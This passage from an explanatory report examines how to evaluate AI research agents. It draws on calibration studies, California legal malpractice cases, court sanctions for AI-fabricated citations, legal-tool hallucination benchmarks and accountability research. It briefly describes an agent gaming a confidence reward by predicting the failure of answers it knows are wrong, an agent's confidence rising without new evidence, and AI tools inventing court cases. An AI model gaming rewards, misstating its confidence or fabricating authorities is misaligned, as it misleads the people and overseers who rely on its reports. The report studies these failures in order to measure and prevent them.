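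Falling confidence can be just as uninformative. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates partway through the work, Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 17% between the first and third quarters of the work, and it fell about as much on tasks that went on to succeed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models over up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also found that averaging over all stages could hide overconfidence late in the work, when an agent writes its answer.

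### Training agents to state better confidence

If asking isn't enough, developers can include stated confidence in the reward. Xuan and colleagues did this with three small Qwen models that searched a copy of Wikipedia. Their simplest reward gives 1 point for a right answer, then subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. On Natural Questions, this reward cut the smallest model's calibration error from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy also fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

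The arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose the agent's answer has probability *s* of being right and the agent says so. Its expected reward is

*s* − *s*(1 − *s*) = *s*²

An agent that raises its chance of being right from zero to 20% therefore gains only 0.04 points. A hopeless answer given with 0% confidence receives no penalty, because the agent has correctly predicted that it would fail. The Brier score was hard to game this way when the claims were fixed in advance, but here the agent chooses the claim it will be judged on, and it can easily forecast the failure of an answer it knows is wrong.

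Xuan and colleagues prefer a reward that gives at least 1 point for any right answer and never more than 0 for a wrong one. With confidence *q*, a right answer scores 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) and a wrong one scores −*β*₂*q*². If both constants are 1, an agent that honestly reports its chance of being right, *s*, has an expected score of *s* + *s*², so raising that chance from zero to 20% adds 0.24. With this reward, the smallest model lost no accuracy, scoring 45.5%, and its calibration error fell to 0.30. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.19, again with no loss of accuracy.

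Liu and colleagues used about 2,000 examples to train models to judge whether each passage was useful before answering. This reduced calibration error by 10.9% on familiar kinds of questions and 8.0% on others. When passages contradict each other, their rule is to fall back on what the model already knows. That may suit a chatbot that has three passages and can't get more, but it is poor advice for a research agent. In the non-compete example, the Code and the Texas order conflict, and the agent has to work out which one prevails.

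### From short answers to whole reports

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions with known answers, often with tight limits on searching. A long report may contain dozens of claims, some of which nobody can yet mark right or wrong. Xuan and colleagues say their training does not address long reports, and their models were far smaller than those in commercial research agents.

Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built an agent that estimates its confidence as it researches a report. A planner divides the topic into sections, and a researcher turns each section into search queries. A specially trained search model works through each query by thinking, searching and reading, updating a confidence score along the way. The score comes from a separate part of the network, which is trained together with the rest. The training rewards both right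 answers and suitable confidence. A writer then assembles the results.

The measured gain was small. On a set of search questions, the search model's calibration error was 0.34, against 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4, the best of six general models. Yuan and colleagues also scored the finished reports for qualities such as depth and readability, but didn't measure whether the confidence attached to the reports' claims was calibrated. The agent got 34 points for its reports, and Google's Gemini Deep Research got 49. Yuan and colleagues describe the confidence score as a measure of how well the evidence supports the current conclusion, which isn't quite the probability that the answer is right.

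One of their published traces shows that an agent's confidence score can rise without new evidence. The agent was researching the investment principles of the Chinese businessman Duan Yongping. Its first search returned a one-sentence summary of three principles, and its confidence was 3. It then opened that result, which contained only the same sentence, and its confidence rose to 8.

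## How do courts judge a lawyer's research?

A client who asks a divorce lawyer whether she can claim half of her husband's pension is in much the same position as the manager who asks an agent about non-compete clauses. She can't easily check the answer, and years may pass before she learns whether it was right. If she then sues the lawyer, a court has to decide how well the lawyer researched the question. Between 1975 and 1985, California courts judged lawyers' research in three cases on almost the same point of law, and the lawyers had done very different amounts of reading.

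### What a client has to prove

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. According to Wisotsky (2002), in *Appellate Malpractice*, a client must prove four elements:

- **Duty:** the lawyer owed the client reasonable care, which follows from having taken the client on.
- **Breach:** the lawyer fell short of that care.
- **Causation:** the breach led to the client's loss.
- **Damage:** the loss is real and not speculative.

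Courts consider a lawyer's research when deciding whether the lawyer breached the duty of care. The lawyer must have shown the skill and care that a reasonable lawyer would have shown in the same kind of case at the time of the work, but not extraordinary diligence. The client usually needs another lawyer to testify about what a competent lawyer would have done, unless the lapse is as obvious as a missed deadline.

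Causation and damage depend on results. Most courts apply a "but for" test, under which the client must show that they would have won if the lawyer had done the job properly. A lawyer who researched a hopeless case badly therefore owes nothing. In the terms used for research agents, the client has to show a low process score and a bad outcome, and prove that the poor research caused the outcome.

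### Three divorces

In California, most of what either spouse earns during the marriage is community property. Both spouses own it equally, and a court divides it at divorce. For decades it was unclear whether community property included a military pension.

Rosemary Smith hired Jerome Lewis in February 1967 to handle her divorce from a general in the California National Guard, who was already drawing a state pension of $796 a month. According to the California Supreme Court's *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), Lewis told her the pension was not community property and filed for divorce three days later without mentioning it. He had done no research, though the standard legal encyclopedias all said that vested pensions, those an employee can no longer lose, were generally community property. After the divorce, Smith asked him to research the question, and he found a remark in her favour in *French v.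 French*, a 1941 decision. He asked the divorce court to reopen the case, but it was too late. A jury awarded her $100,000.

Lewis argued that a lawyer isn't liable for a mistake on a point that well-informed lawyers consider doubtful. This argument had some force for a smaller federal pension that the general would receive from 1983, since reasonable lawyers did disagree about federal pensions. The court accepted that a lawyer need not predict how judges will settle an open question, but held that the lawyer must still "undertake reasonable research" and make an informed decision. It said a lawyer needs to know both the elementary principles that well-informed lawyers know and the further rules that "may readily be found by standard research techniques". The court also considered the stakes. Apart from the pension, the couple had little after 24 years of marriage except a small amount of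 equity in a house, some furniture, $2,800 in shares and two cars with money owing on them.

Courts elsewhere have used the same formula. Tjaden's *Canadian Cases on Legal Research Malpractice* describes how the Supreme Court of Canada quoted it in a case against lawyers who had missed a statute that voided their clients' mortgage. The court added that lawyers need not know all the law from memory, but must know enough to recognize when they need to look something up. A research agent needs the same ability. The agent that stopped after reading the non-compete rule in the Code read it without trouble but failed to notice that there was something else to check.

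In 1970 Frank Damrell, a former judge, told his client Stella Davis that her husband's federal military pension was not community property, much the same advice as Lewis gave. In 1974 the California Supreme Court decided the opposite in another couple's case, *Marriage of Fithian*, and Davis sued. In *Davis v. Damrell* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld a ruling for Damrell made without a trial. He had followed the law on pensions for years, including the scholarly debate over when a pension vests. He had also closely watched *Wissner v. Wissner*, in which the US Supreme Court let a federal statute on military life insurance override state property law, and he expected federal law to override it for pensions too. The court held that his error was not negligence because the law had been unsettled at the time and his advice rested on an informed judgment.

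Davis also complained that Damrell had presented a disputed question as settled. The court required careful research but held that he had no duty to tell her about the doubt, since such a warning would make his professional judgment "meaningless". This is a poor model for research agents, because a client who is told only "no" will drop a claim she might have pressed had she known it was a toss-up.

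Eugene Mash did far less work than Damrell. In 1971 he represented Marcella Aloy, whose husband had served over twenty years and could retire whenever he liked. Mash didn't claim a share of the pension for her. When he was later asked for his authority, he could name only *French*, which contains the remark that had changed Lewis's mind. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered whether federal law overrode state law. A trial court nevertheless ruled for him without a trial, and Aloy appealed.

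### Was Mash right?

By then Mash had a defence that Lewis had lacked. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held in *McCarty v. McCarty* that states could not treat military retirement pay as community property, as Mash had told his client ten years before. But the law had since changed.

| Year | Event | Could a California court divide a military pension? |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–71 | Lewis, Damrell and Mash advise their clients | Unsettled for federal pensions |
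| 1974 | *Fithian* | Yes |
| 1981 | *McCarty* | No |
| 1983 | An act of Congress reversing *McCarty* takes effect | Yes |

In *Aloy v. Mash* (1985), the California Supreme Court reversed the trial court by four votes to three. Justice Kaus, writing for the majority, first compared the two lawyers' research. Damrell had known and weighed the relevant decisions, whereas Mash had acted on "an incomplete reading of a single case", which a jury could find negligent.

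Kaus then considered whether Mash's failure to claim the pension had harmed his client. If Mash had claimed it, she would probably have received money, because California courts were dividing such pensions after 1974. Mash argued that the client's case might have gone to the US Supreme Court and led to the *McCarty* ruling earlier. Kaus thought this unlikely because the Court had refused to review *Fithian* and then a similar case in the mid-1970s.

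The remaining argument was what Kaus called "the serendipity defense", that a lawyer can't be liable for failing to assert a claim that turned out to be worthless. This defense depends on *McCarty* having in some sense been the law all along. But Congress and the courts had undone the ruling so thoroughly, even for earlier divorces, that for most purposes it "not only is not the law but never really was". California's legislature had even let former spouses reopen judgments that became final while *McCarty* was in effect. Kaus thought it would be ironic if the ruling survived mainly to protect a lawyer who had never considered the issues behind it.

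The decision is narrower than it may look. The majority found only that a jury should hear the case, not that Mash was liable. It also didn't decide whether a careless lawyer would be liable if the advice was right and stayed right, because it rejected the premise that this was true of Mash's advice.

Justice Reynoso, joined by two colleagues, wrote that he knew of no case suggesting that a lawyer who gives correct advice can be liable for malpractice. He objected to the "troubling anomaly" that, on an unsettled question, a lawyer whose advice proves wrong may escape liability, as Damrell did, while one whose advice proves right may have to pay damages. Reynoso would have split breach into two steps. A judge would first decide whether the advice was wrong, given the legal authority available at the time. How the lawyer arrived at the advice would matter only if it was wrong. Because *French*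 was still good law in 1971 and supported Mash's view, Reynoso thought Mash had made no error and the case should end there.

This test is valuable because it leaves lawyers free, as Reynoso wanted, to choose among reasonable answers to an open question without fear of a lawsuit. A jury that dislikes a lawyer's answer may be tempted to find fault with the research. The anomaly matters if the aim is to compensate clients for bad advice, but much less if the aim is to decide whom to hire next. Someone who had to hire either Damrell or Mash for a hundred new clients would surely choose Damrell, however the law on pensions had been settled.

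The three lawyers fit into the four-case table as follows:

| Lawyer | Research | Advice | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | None | Wrong | Careless and wrong | Liable for $100,000 |
| Damrell | Thorough | Wrong after *Fithian* | Careful and wrong | Not liable |
| Mash | Part of one decision | Right under *McCarty*, wrong before and after it | Careless and briefly right | A jury could find him liable |

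(Careful lawyers who turn out to be right seldom meet their clients in court.)

Damrell and Mash gave the same answer, so scoring by outcome would have marked both wrong in 1974, right in 1981 and wrong again in 1983. Scoring by process would have given them different scores in 1971, and those scores would never have needed revision. This case favors process scoring unusually strongly, because the answers to most legal questions don't change twice in a decade.

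### Clifford and Feldman

Philosophers have had a version of the argument between Kaus and Reynoso. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them without having it inspected, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and said he would be "not one jot" less guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford judged the owner by how he came by his belief. The owner had no right to that belief on the evidence he had, and a safe arrival would only have meant that nobody found him out.

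Richard Feldman took a different view in a 2000 paper, also called *The Ethics of Belief*. He argued that what a person ought to believe at a given moment depends on the evidence they have at that moment. In his view, whether to gather more evidence is a practical or moral question, so there is no purely epistemic duty to do so, meaning a duty that comes just from being someone who forms beliefs. A person with little evidence and a suitably modest belief has made no mistake as a believer, though they may well have let somebody down.

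The agent that gives every claim a 50% chance fits this description. Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued in 1998 that anyone unsure of a claim has an epistemic duty to look for more evidence. But people are unsure of countless trivial things, and it's hard to believe they fail in a duty each time they don't investigate one.

Feldman's position fits the law rather well. Lewis had to research the pension because Rosemary Smith had hired him and it was nearly all the couple owned. A stranger with the same hunch about her husband's pension would have had no duty to research it. If that is right, poor calibration and poor diligence are different kinds of fault. An agent that states 95% confidence on little evidence misjudges what it has found. Correcting the stated confidence would fix that, but an agent that stopped researching too early would still have failed the person relying on it.

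### No damage, no claim

A malpractice claim requires harm as well as negligence, so even Clifford's shipowner would have had little to fear from one if the ship had arrived. Justice Clark, dissenting in *Smith v. Lewis*, was willing to assume that Lewis had been negligent, but doubted that better research would have won Smith a share of the pension. By his count, every spouse who had sought such a share in a reported California case before 1967 had lost. Smith had also received nearly all the other property and $300 a month in alimony, which a court might have cut if it had given her part of the pension. The majority left causation to the jury, which had found for Smith.

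In *Ruchti v. Goldfein* (1980), an appeal court decided a wife's claim against her divorce lawyer by considering whether she had lost anything. The lawyer had failed to get her a share of her husband's pension, which had not vested. When the couple divorced, California law treated such pensions as the employee's own. The California Supreme Court changed that in 1976, but the appeal court held that the wife had no right to a share at the time of the divorce, and so could not sue her lawyer for failing to get one. On that reasoning, the amount of research the lawyer had done made no difference.

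Proving what would have happened is often hard, and some courts have softened the requirement. Wisotsky describes a Louisiana rule that a negligent lawyer must show that the client would have lost anyway. In an Ohio case, a federal appeals court let a client claim for a lost chance to settle without proving that the appeal would have succeeded. In both cases the lawyer had missed a filing deadline, so there was no result for the client to point to.

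Courts have good reason to insist on damage, because a malpractice award repays a loss. An overseer who scores a research agent isn't compensating anyone, so this reason doesn't apply. The causation test is still useful for finding out which parts of an investigation matter, such as the search for court rulings in the non-compete example.

### Rules aimed at the inquiry

Some legal rules let courts judge a lawyer's investigation whether or not anyone lost money. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to the court in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The lawyer must believe this, and the belief must be "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A judge can punish a breach with a fine or other sanction, which should be no harsher than deterrence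 requires.

Courts disagree about whether Rule 11 allows sanctions against a lawyer who files without investigating if the complaint turns out to be well founded. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), lawyers had sued a company based on a newspaper article and a complaint another lawyer had drafted. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld sanctions without considering whether the suit might have had merit. It quoted an earlier judge's remark that "a shot in the dark is a sanctionable event", even when it hits. But the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Keegan* (1996) that a judge may not sanction a well-founded complaint just because the lawyer failed to investigate before filing it. The Third Circuit's reading is close to Clifford, and the Ninth Circuit's is close to Reynoso.

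Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), which sets the US constitutional standard for criminal defence, a convicted person can get a new trial or sentence if their lawyer's work was unreasonable and affected the case badly enough. They must show a reasonable probability that competent work would have led to a different result, enough to undermine confidence in the verdict or sentence. The US Supreme Court said that a lawyer must either investigate reasonably or reasonably decide that a particular investigation is unnecessary. A strategy chosen after thorough investigation is almost impossible to challenge, while one chosen after partial investigation is reasonable only to the extent that the lawyer had good reason to limit the investigation. The Court also told judges to avoid hindsight, which is sound advice because experiments show that people rate the same decision lower when they know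 it turned out badly.

*Wiggins v. Smith* (2003) shows how to judge a lawyer's decision to stop investigating. Kevin Wiggins's lawyers had records of his time in foster care and a short report that mentioned a miserable childhood. They looked no further, although the public defender's office had money for a social worker to study his past. A later study found years of severe physical and sexual abuse, which the jury had not heard about when it sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court held that judges must consider both what a lawyer already knew and whether that knowledge would have led a reasonable lawyer to look further. It also found that the lawyers' failure had prejudiced Wiggins's case, because at least one juror might well have voted against death after hearing about the abuse.

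In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), the Supreme Court faulted a lawyer for not looking up a single rule about funding. Anthony Ray Hinton's murder convictions depended on whether bullets had come from a revolver found at his home. His lawyer thought the state would pay at most $1,000 for an expert, and hired one he knew to be inadequate because nobody better would work for that. But Alabama had removed the limit more than a year earlier. The Court stressed that the error was failing to look up the funding law, not choosing a weak expert, and called that failure "a quintessential example of unreasonable performance". It sent the case back for the Alabama courts to decide whether the error had prejudiced Hinton's defense. Hinton left prison in 2015, after nearly thirty years on death row.

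So under *Strickland*, judges examine the inquiry closely and then consider the result. The Court even allowed them to reject a claim for lack of prejudice without assessing the lawyer's work, because the purpose of such a claim is to find verdicts and sentences that can't be trusted, "not to grade counsel's performance". Someone testing a research agent before release does want to grade its performance, and in that respect is closer to a judge applying Rule 11.

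### Citations that nobody checked

Since 2023, courts have had to judge a great deal of research done by AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) traces this to *Mata v. Avianca*, where a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most of the people involved had no lawyer, but Hicks reports more than 800 cases with licensed lawyers. A separate British list had reached 100 suspected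 or confirmed cases by October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

The quarterly figures are now falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools and doesn't regard the total as large. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions. The database also covers only what courts notice, and an invented case is much easier to notice than a real one that doesn't support the argument.

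In July 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 advised that how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. Judges have since been stricter about citations. In June 2025 the High Court in London, ruling on *Ayinde* and a related case, said that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources. That September a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, where 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", whatever its source. It also refused to award the opposing side its costs, partly because those lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

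The Nebraska Supreme Court went further on 4 December 2026 in *State v. Smith*, as Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports. A lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that did not exist. She admitted that she had not checked enough, but denied using generative AI to write that part and couldn't explain where the cases came from. The court never found out where they came from, but it struck the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, because a lawyer has to verify authorities with or without AI.

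A lawyer who hands the work to someone else is still responsible for it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026) covers a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional conduct rules. One of them had received the brief at the last minute and was spared the $3,000 sanctions imposed on the others. Courts also act on errors by prosecutors and judges. Charlotin's database lists a Georgia murder case in which both the prosecutor and the trial judge relied on fabricated citations. In May 2026 the state's supreme court threw out the trial judge's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Lawyers can also be fined for fabricated evidence. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* (2026) concerns police testimony that ChatGPT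 had made up.

These rulings punish poor research, but courts usually discover it through a defect in the finished document. If a cited case doesn't exist, almost certainly nobody looked it up in a law library or database. A lawyer who checked nothing but happened to get real citations would rarely come to a judge's attention. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an exception, a federal case from October 2026 in which the author of several filings admitted to taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. An overseer with an agent's trace can see whether the agent opened the case, without waiting for an admission.

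### What must a lawyer verify?

At a minimum, each authority a lawyer cites must exist and the citation must be accurate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state court rule that requires filers to verify both, and *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed something similar.

Hicks distinguishes four mistakes, which take increasing effort to catch. Software can detect a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Someone has to read a real case carefully to see that it doesn't support the point. A citator will usually show whether a later court has overturned it. Recognizing an argument that harms the client, such as a needless concession, takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. She cites the legal AI company Harvey's tests of AI-written briefs, in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or relied on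 decisions that courts had set aside.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that a cited authority must not only be real but also support the particular claim, in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. The agent that cited the non-compete rule would fail this test even though it cited the rule accurately.

### How often are legal research tools wrong?

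How much checking is reasonable depends partly on how often the tools are wrong. The best-known figures come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), which tested commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That was less often than GPT-4 on its own, but some vendors had promised "hallucination-free" citations.

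*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems built for research, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. On 149 questions about the EU's data protection law, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 20% to 48%. The system that used GPT-5 with a simple keyword search was among the best. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but its average answer contained about 18 claims. If errors were spread evenly at that rate, about 24% of answers would contain one, close to the 20% observed. A reader who checks one claim at random will therefore usually find it supported, even if another claim in the same answer is not.

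Das and colleagues also report that as few as 8% of the same system's answers about a French-language civil code contained an unsupported claim. That figure is doubtful because they report that 17% of the same answers contained a contradicted claim. They count contradicted claims as unsupported, so the two figures cannot both be correct.

In the most demanding test of commercial tools, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked Westlaw's and Lexis+'s survey tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular US states have particular rules on unemployment insurance. They put the same questions to STARA, a research system that some of them helped develop at Stanford.

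| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of existing rules it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, while Lexis+'s missed most of the rules. Westlaw's errors may be partly due to its limit of 300 characters per query, which forced Afane and colleagues to cut most of the background from each question.

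Lawyers make mistakes too. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 research questions in 2025. One of the vendors, Alexi, reports that its product was accurate on 80% and the lawyers on 71%. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders did not take part. All these figures also go out of date quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each study as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks. The newest model that Das and colleagues tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. Newer models do not always invent fewer citations, though. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version from mid-2024.

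The answer key can be wrong as well. Afane and colleagues took theirs from an annual survey that US Department of Labor lawyers spend more than six months compiling. When they read the statutes behind STARA's apparent mistakes, they found that many of its answers were right and the lawyers had missed the law. For example, the survey had overlooked five states with programmes that let unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues lacked the resources to recheck the commercial tools' errors, which were far more numerous, so the 92% isn't comparable with the other scores in the table. They could make the corrections only because STARA had cited the statute behind each answer.

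## Does judging people on process or on results work better?

Economists have worked out when an employer should look at how people work as well as what they achieve, and psychologists have tested judging people on each in experiments. In the largest experiment, forecasters judged on their results were more accurate than those judged on their process, but gave explanations that changed fewer minds. Court cases can't show whether judging lawyers on their research makes them better researchers, because nobody compares the same law practice under two sets of rules.

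### When is it worth watching the work?

Economists usually start with an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries. The worker's result depends on both effort and luck, so a good result is imperfect evidence of hard work. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains the informativeness principle, which he and Steven Shavell published in 1979. Under this principle, pay should depend on a signal other than the result if, and only if, the employer can observe it and it adds information about what the worker did beyond what the result reveals.

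In the simplest version, the worker chooses between high and low effort. Let *f*_H be the probability of what the employer observes if effort is high, and *f*_L the probability if effort is low. The best pay *s* then satisfies

1/*u*′(*s*) = *λ* + *μ*(1 − *f*_L/*f*_H)

*u*′(*s*) is the value of an extra dollar to the worker, which falls as pay rises, so the left side grows with pay. The constant *λ* sets the basic level of pay, and *μ* sets the strength of the incentive. Pay also depends on the ratio *f*_H/*f*_L, which measures how strongly the observation indicates high effort. The worker gets a bonus when the ratio is above 1 and a deduction when it is below 1.

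Suppose a law firm's careful researchers answer 90% of questions correctly and its careless ones 60%. The careful ones search for court rulings on 95% of questions and the careless ones on 20%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each kind of researcher is right equally often with and without the search.

| What the firm observes | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
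| Right answer, searched | 85.5% | 12% | 7.1 |
| Right answer, didn't search | 4.5% | 48% | 0.09 |
| Wrong answer, searched | 9.5% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Wrong answer, didn't search | 0.5% | 32% | 0.02 |

A firm that saw only the answers would pay a bonus for every right one and deduct money for every wrong one. A firm that also saw the searches would do the opposite in the two middle rows, paying a small bonus for a wrong answer after a proper search and deducting money for a right answer without one. The California courts treated Damrell and Mash much as the second firm would.

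Even a very noisy signal is worth using unless the result already contains all the information it could add. Holmström illustrates this exception with burglary insurance. If a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take, the insurer should make the homeowner pay a fixed amount after any burglary, regardless of the size of the loss. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends the principle to cases that Holmström's proof did not cover.

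The principle applies to workers who dislike risk. If pay depends only on results, a careful worker sometimes loses money through bad luck, and the employer must pay more on average to compensate. Extra signals reduce the role of luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring brings no gain when the worker is risk neutral, meaning the worker cares only about average pay. The worker can then pay the employer a fixed fee, keep the full value of the results, and choose the right amount of effort without being monitored.

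The table also assumes that careless researchers still search only 20% of the time once the firm starts paying for searches. If they learn to run searches without reading what comes back, a search stops being evidence of care.

### Experts who say what looks clever

Watching people can also make them act worse. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models experts who want their clients to think they are good at their job. The example below is Prat's, with auditors in place of his unnamed experts.

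Suppose half of all companies are hiding losses, and half of all auditors are good. When a company is hiding losses, a good auditor always sees signs of it. When it isn't, a good auditor still sees such signs half the time. A bad auditor sees them half the time in either case. Auditors don't know which kind they are, and each has to say whether a company is hiding losses.

If the client learns only whether the auditor was right, the auditor does best by reporting an honest impression. A right answer raises the client's estimate of the probability that the auditor is good from 50% to 60%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 40%. Honest auditors are right five times out of eight.

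Now suppose that the client also sees what the auditor said, and expects honesty:

| | Company is hiding losses | Company is not |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor says "hiding losses" | 67% | 50% |
| Auditor says "not hiding losses" | 0% | 50% |

The figures show how strongly the client believes the auditor is good. An auditor who says "hiding losses" never looks worse than one who says the opposite, and sometimes looks much better, because a good auditor never misses hidden losses. Every auditor therefore has a reason to say it, whatever they have seen, so the client can't rely on them to report honestly. At best, the client gets an answer that is right half the time and learns nothing about which auditors are good.

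This is consistent with Holmström's result. His employer can write a contract that rewards the worker for whatever the employer observes, while Prat's expert has no such contract and cares only about looking able. Watching the expert doesn't always do harm, because experts conform only when one answer makes them look much better than the other. If good auditors were right about at least three-quarters of the honest companies, instead of half, auditors would still report honestly, and the client would gain by seeing what they said.

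In this model, the client sees the expert's decision but not the reading that led to it. The same pressure could still affect any visible step that people expect of a good investigator. For example, an analyst might consult a famous source because doing so looks thorough, even though a less familiar one would be more useful.

Prat also found that clients can watch experts more closely when results are easier to see, because "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". For a question like the one about superbugs, the overseer wants to grade the investigation because the results are years away, but the same delay makes conformity hardest to prevent.

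There is little real-world evidence for the theory. Prat mentions research from 1992 on US pension funds, whose clients choose managers after hearing them explain their strategies. Those funds did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. That fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

### Graders who know the result

People trying to judge a decision on its merits find it hard to ignore how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from −3 for inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation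 succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the odds in both versions, so his death gave them no new information about whether the doctor had decided well.

Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the unsuccessful version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Several said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

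Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, showing each person only one version. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original experiment. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not count, although that estimate is rough. Doctors also show this bias, but senior doctors show it less than junior ones.

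Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can fairly treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Judging by the outcome becomes a bias when the judge has already seen everything the decision-maker saw. An overseer with an agent's full trace has seen nearly all of that, and should therefore have the process graded by someone who doesn't yet know whether the answer was right.

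### Early experiments on accountability

Psychologists use the term "process accountability" when people expect to justify how they reached a judgment, and "outcome accountability" when they expect to answer only for whether it was right. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two in experiments where people judged other people's attitudes, and found that process accountability improved judgment. They likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no advice.

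Later laboratory work narrowed this finding. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability when the task was fairly simple, but not when it was "configural", meaning that the significance of one clue depended on another. Legal research is often configural. For example, the significance of the effective date printed in the Code of Federal Regulations depends on whether a court has ruled on the rule. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit from making people justify how they judged.

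Nearly all of these experiments took place in a single session, on tasks where the experimenters knew the answers and luck played little part. The main expected advantage of judging people on results is that they learn from their mistakes, and participants had almost no chance to do so.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, considered whether to judge US intelligence analysts, whose work is much closer to a research agent's, on process or on results. The official standards of 2007 mostly concerned process. They told analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, express uncertainty properly and consider alternatives. They listed accuracy last and warned that it is sometimes hard to establish.

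One argument for judging people on process is that it is fairer, since a sound analysis can fail because of an event nobody could foresee. A forecast can even turn out wrong because policymakers acted on it and prevented the event. People can also manipulate results. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only when profits rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services early to keep the figures rising. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that analysts could similarly improve their results by forecasting more events that are easy to predict.

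But process standards can turn into a ritual that impresses outsiders. Analysts may work on convincing their superiors that they are rigorous instead of on understanding the world. Judging people on results also protects a dissenter whose colleagues rated their method poorly but who turns out to be right. Tetlock and Mellers thought that only careful field trials could show how to balance these arguments.

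### The forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock and Mellers helped to lead, ran such a trial from August 2014 to June 2015. The team was competing in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The 137 questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters gave probabilities, explained them in writing, and could change them until each question closed.

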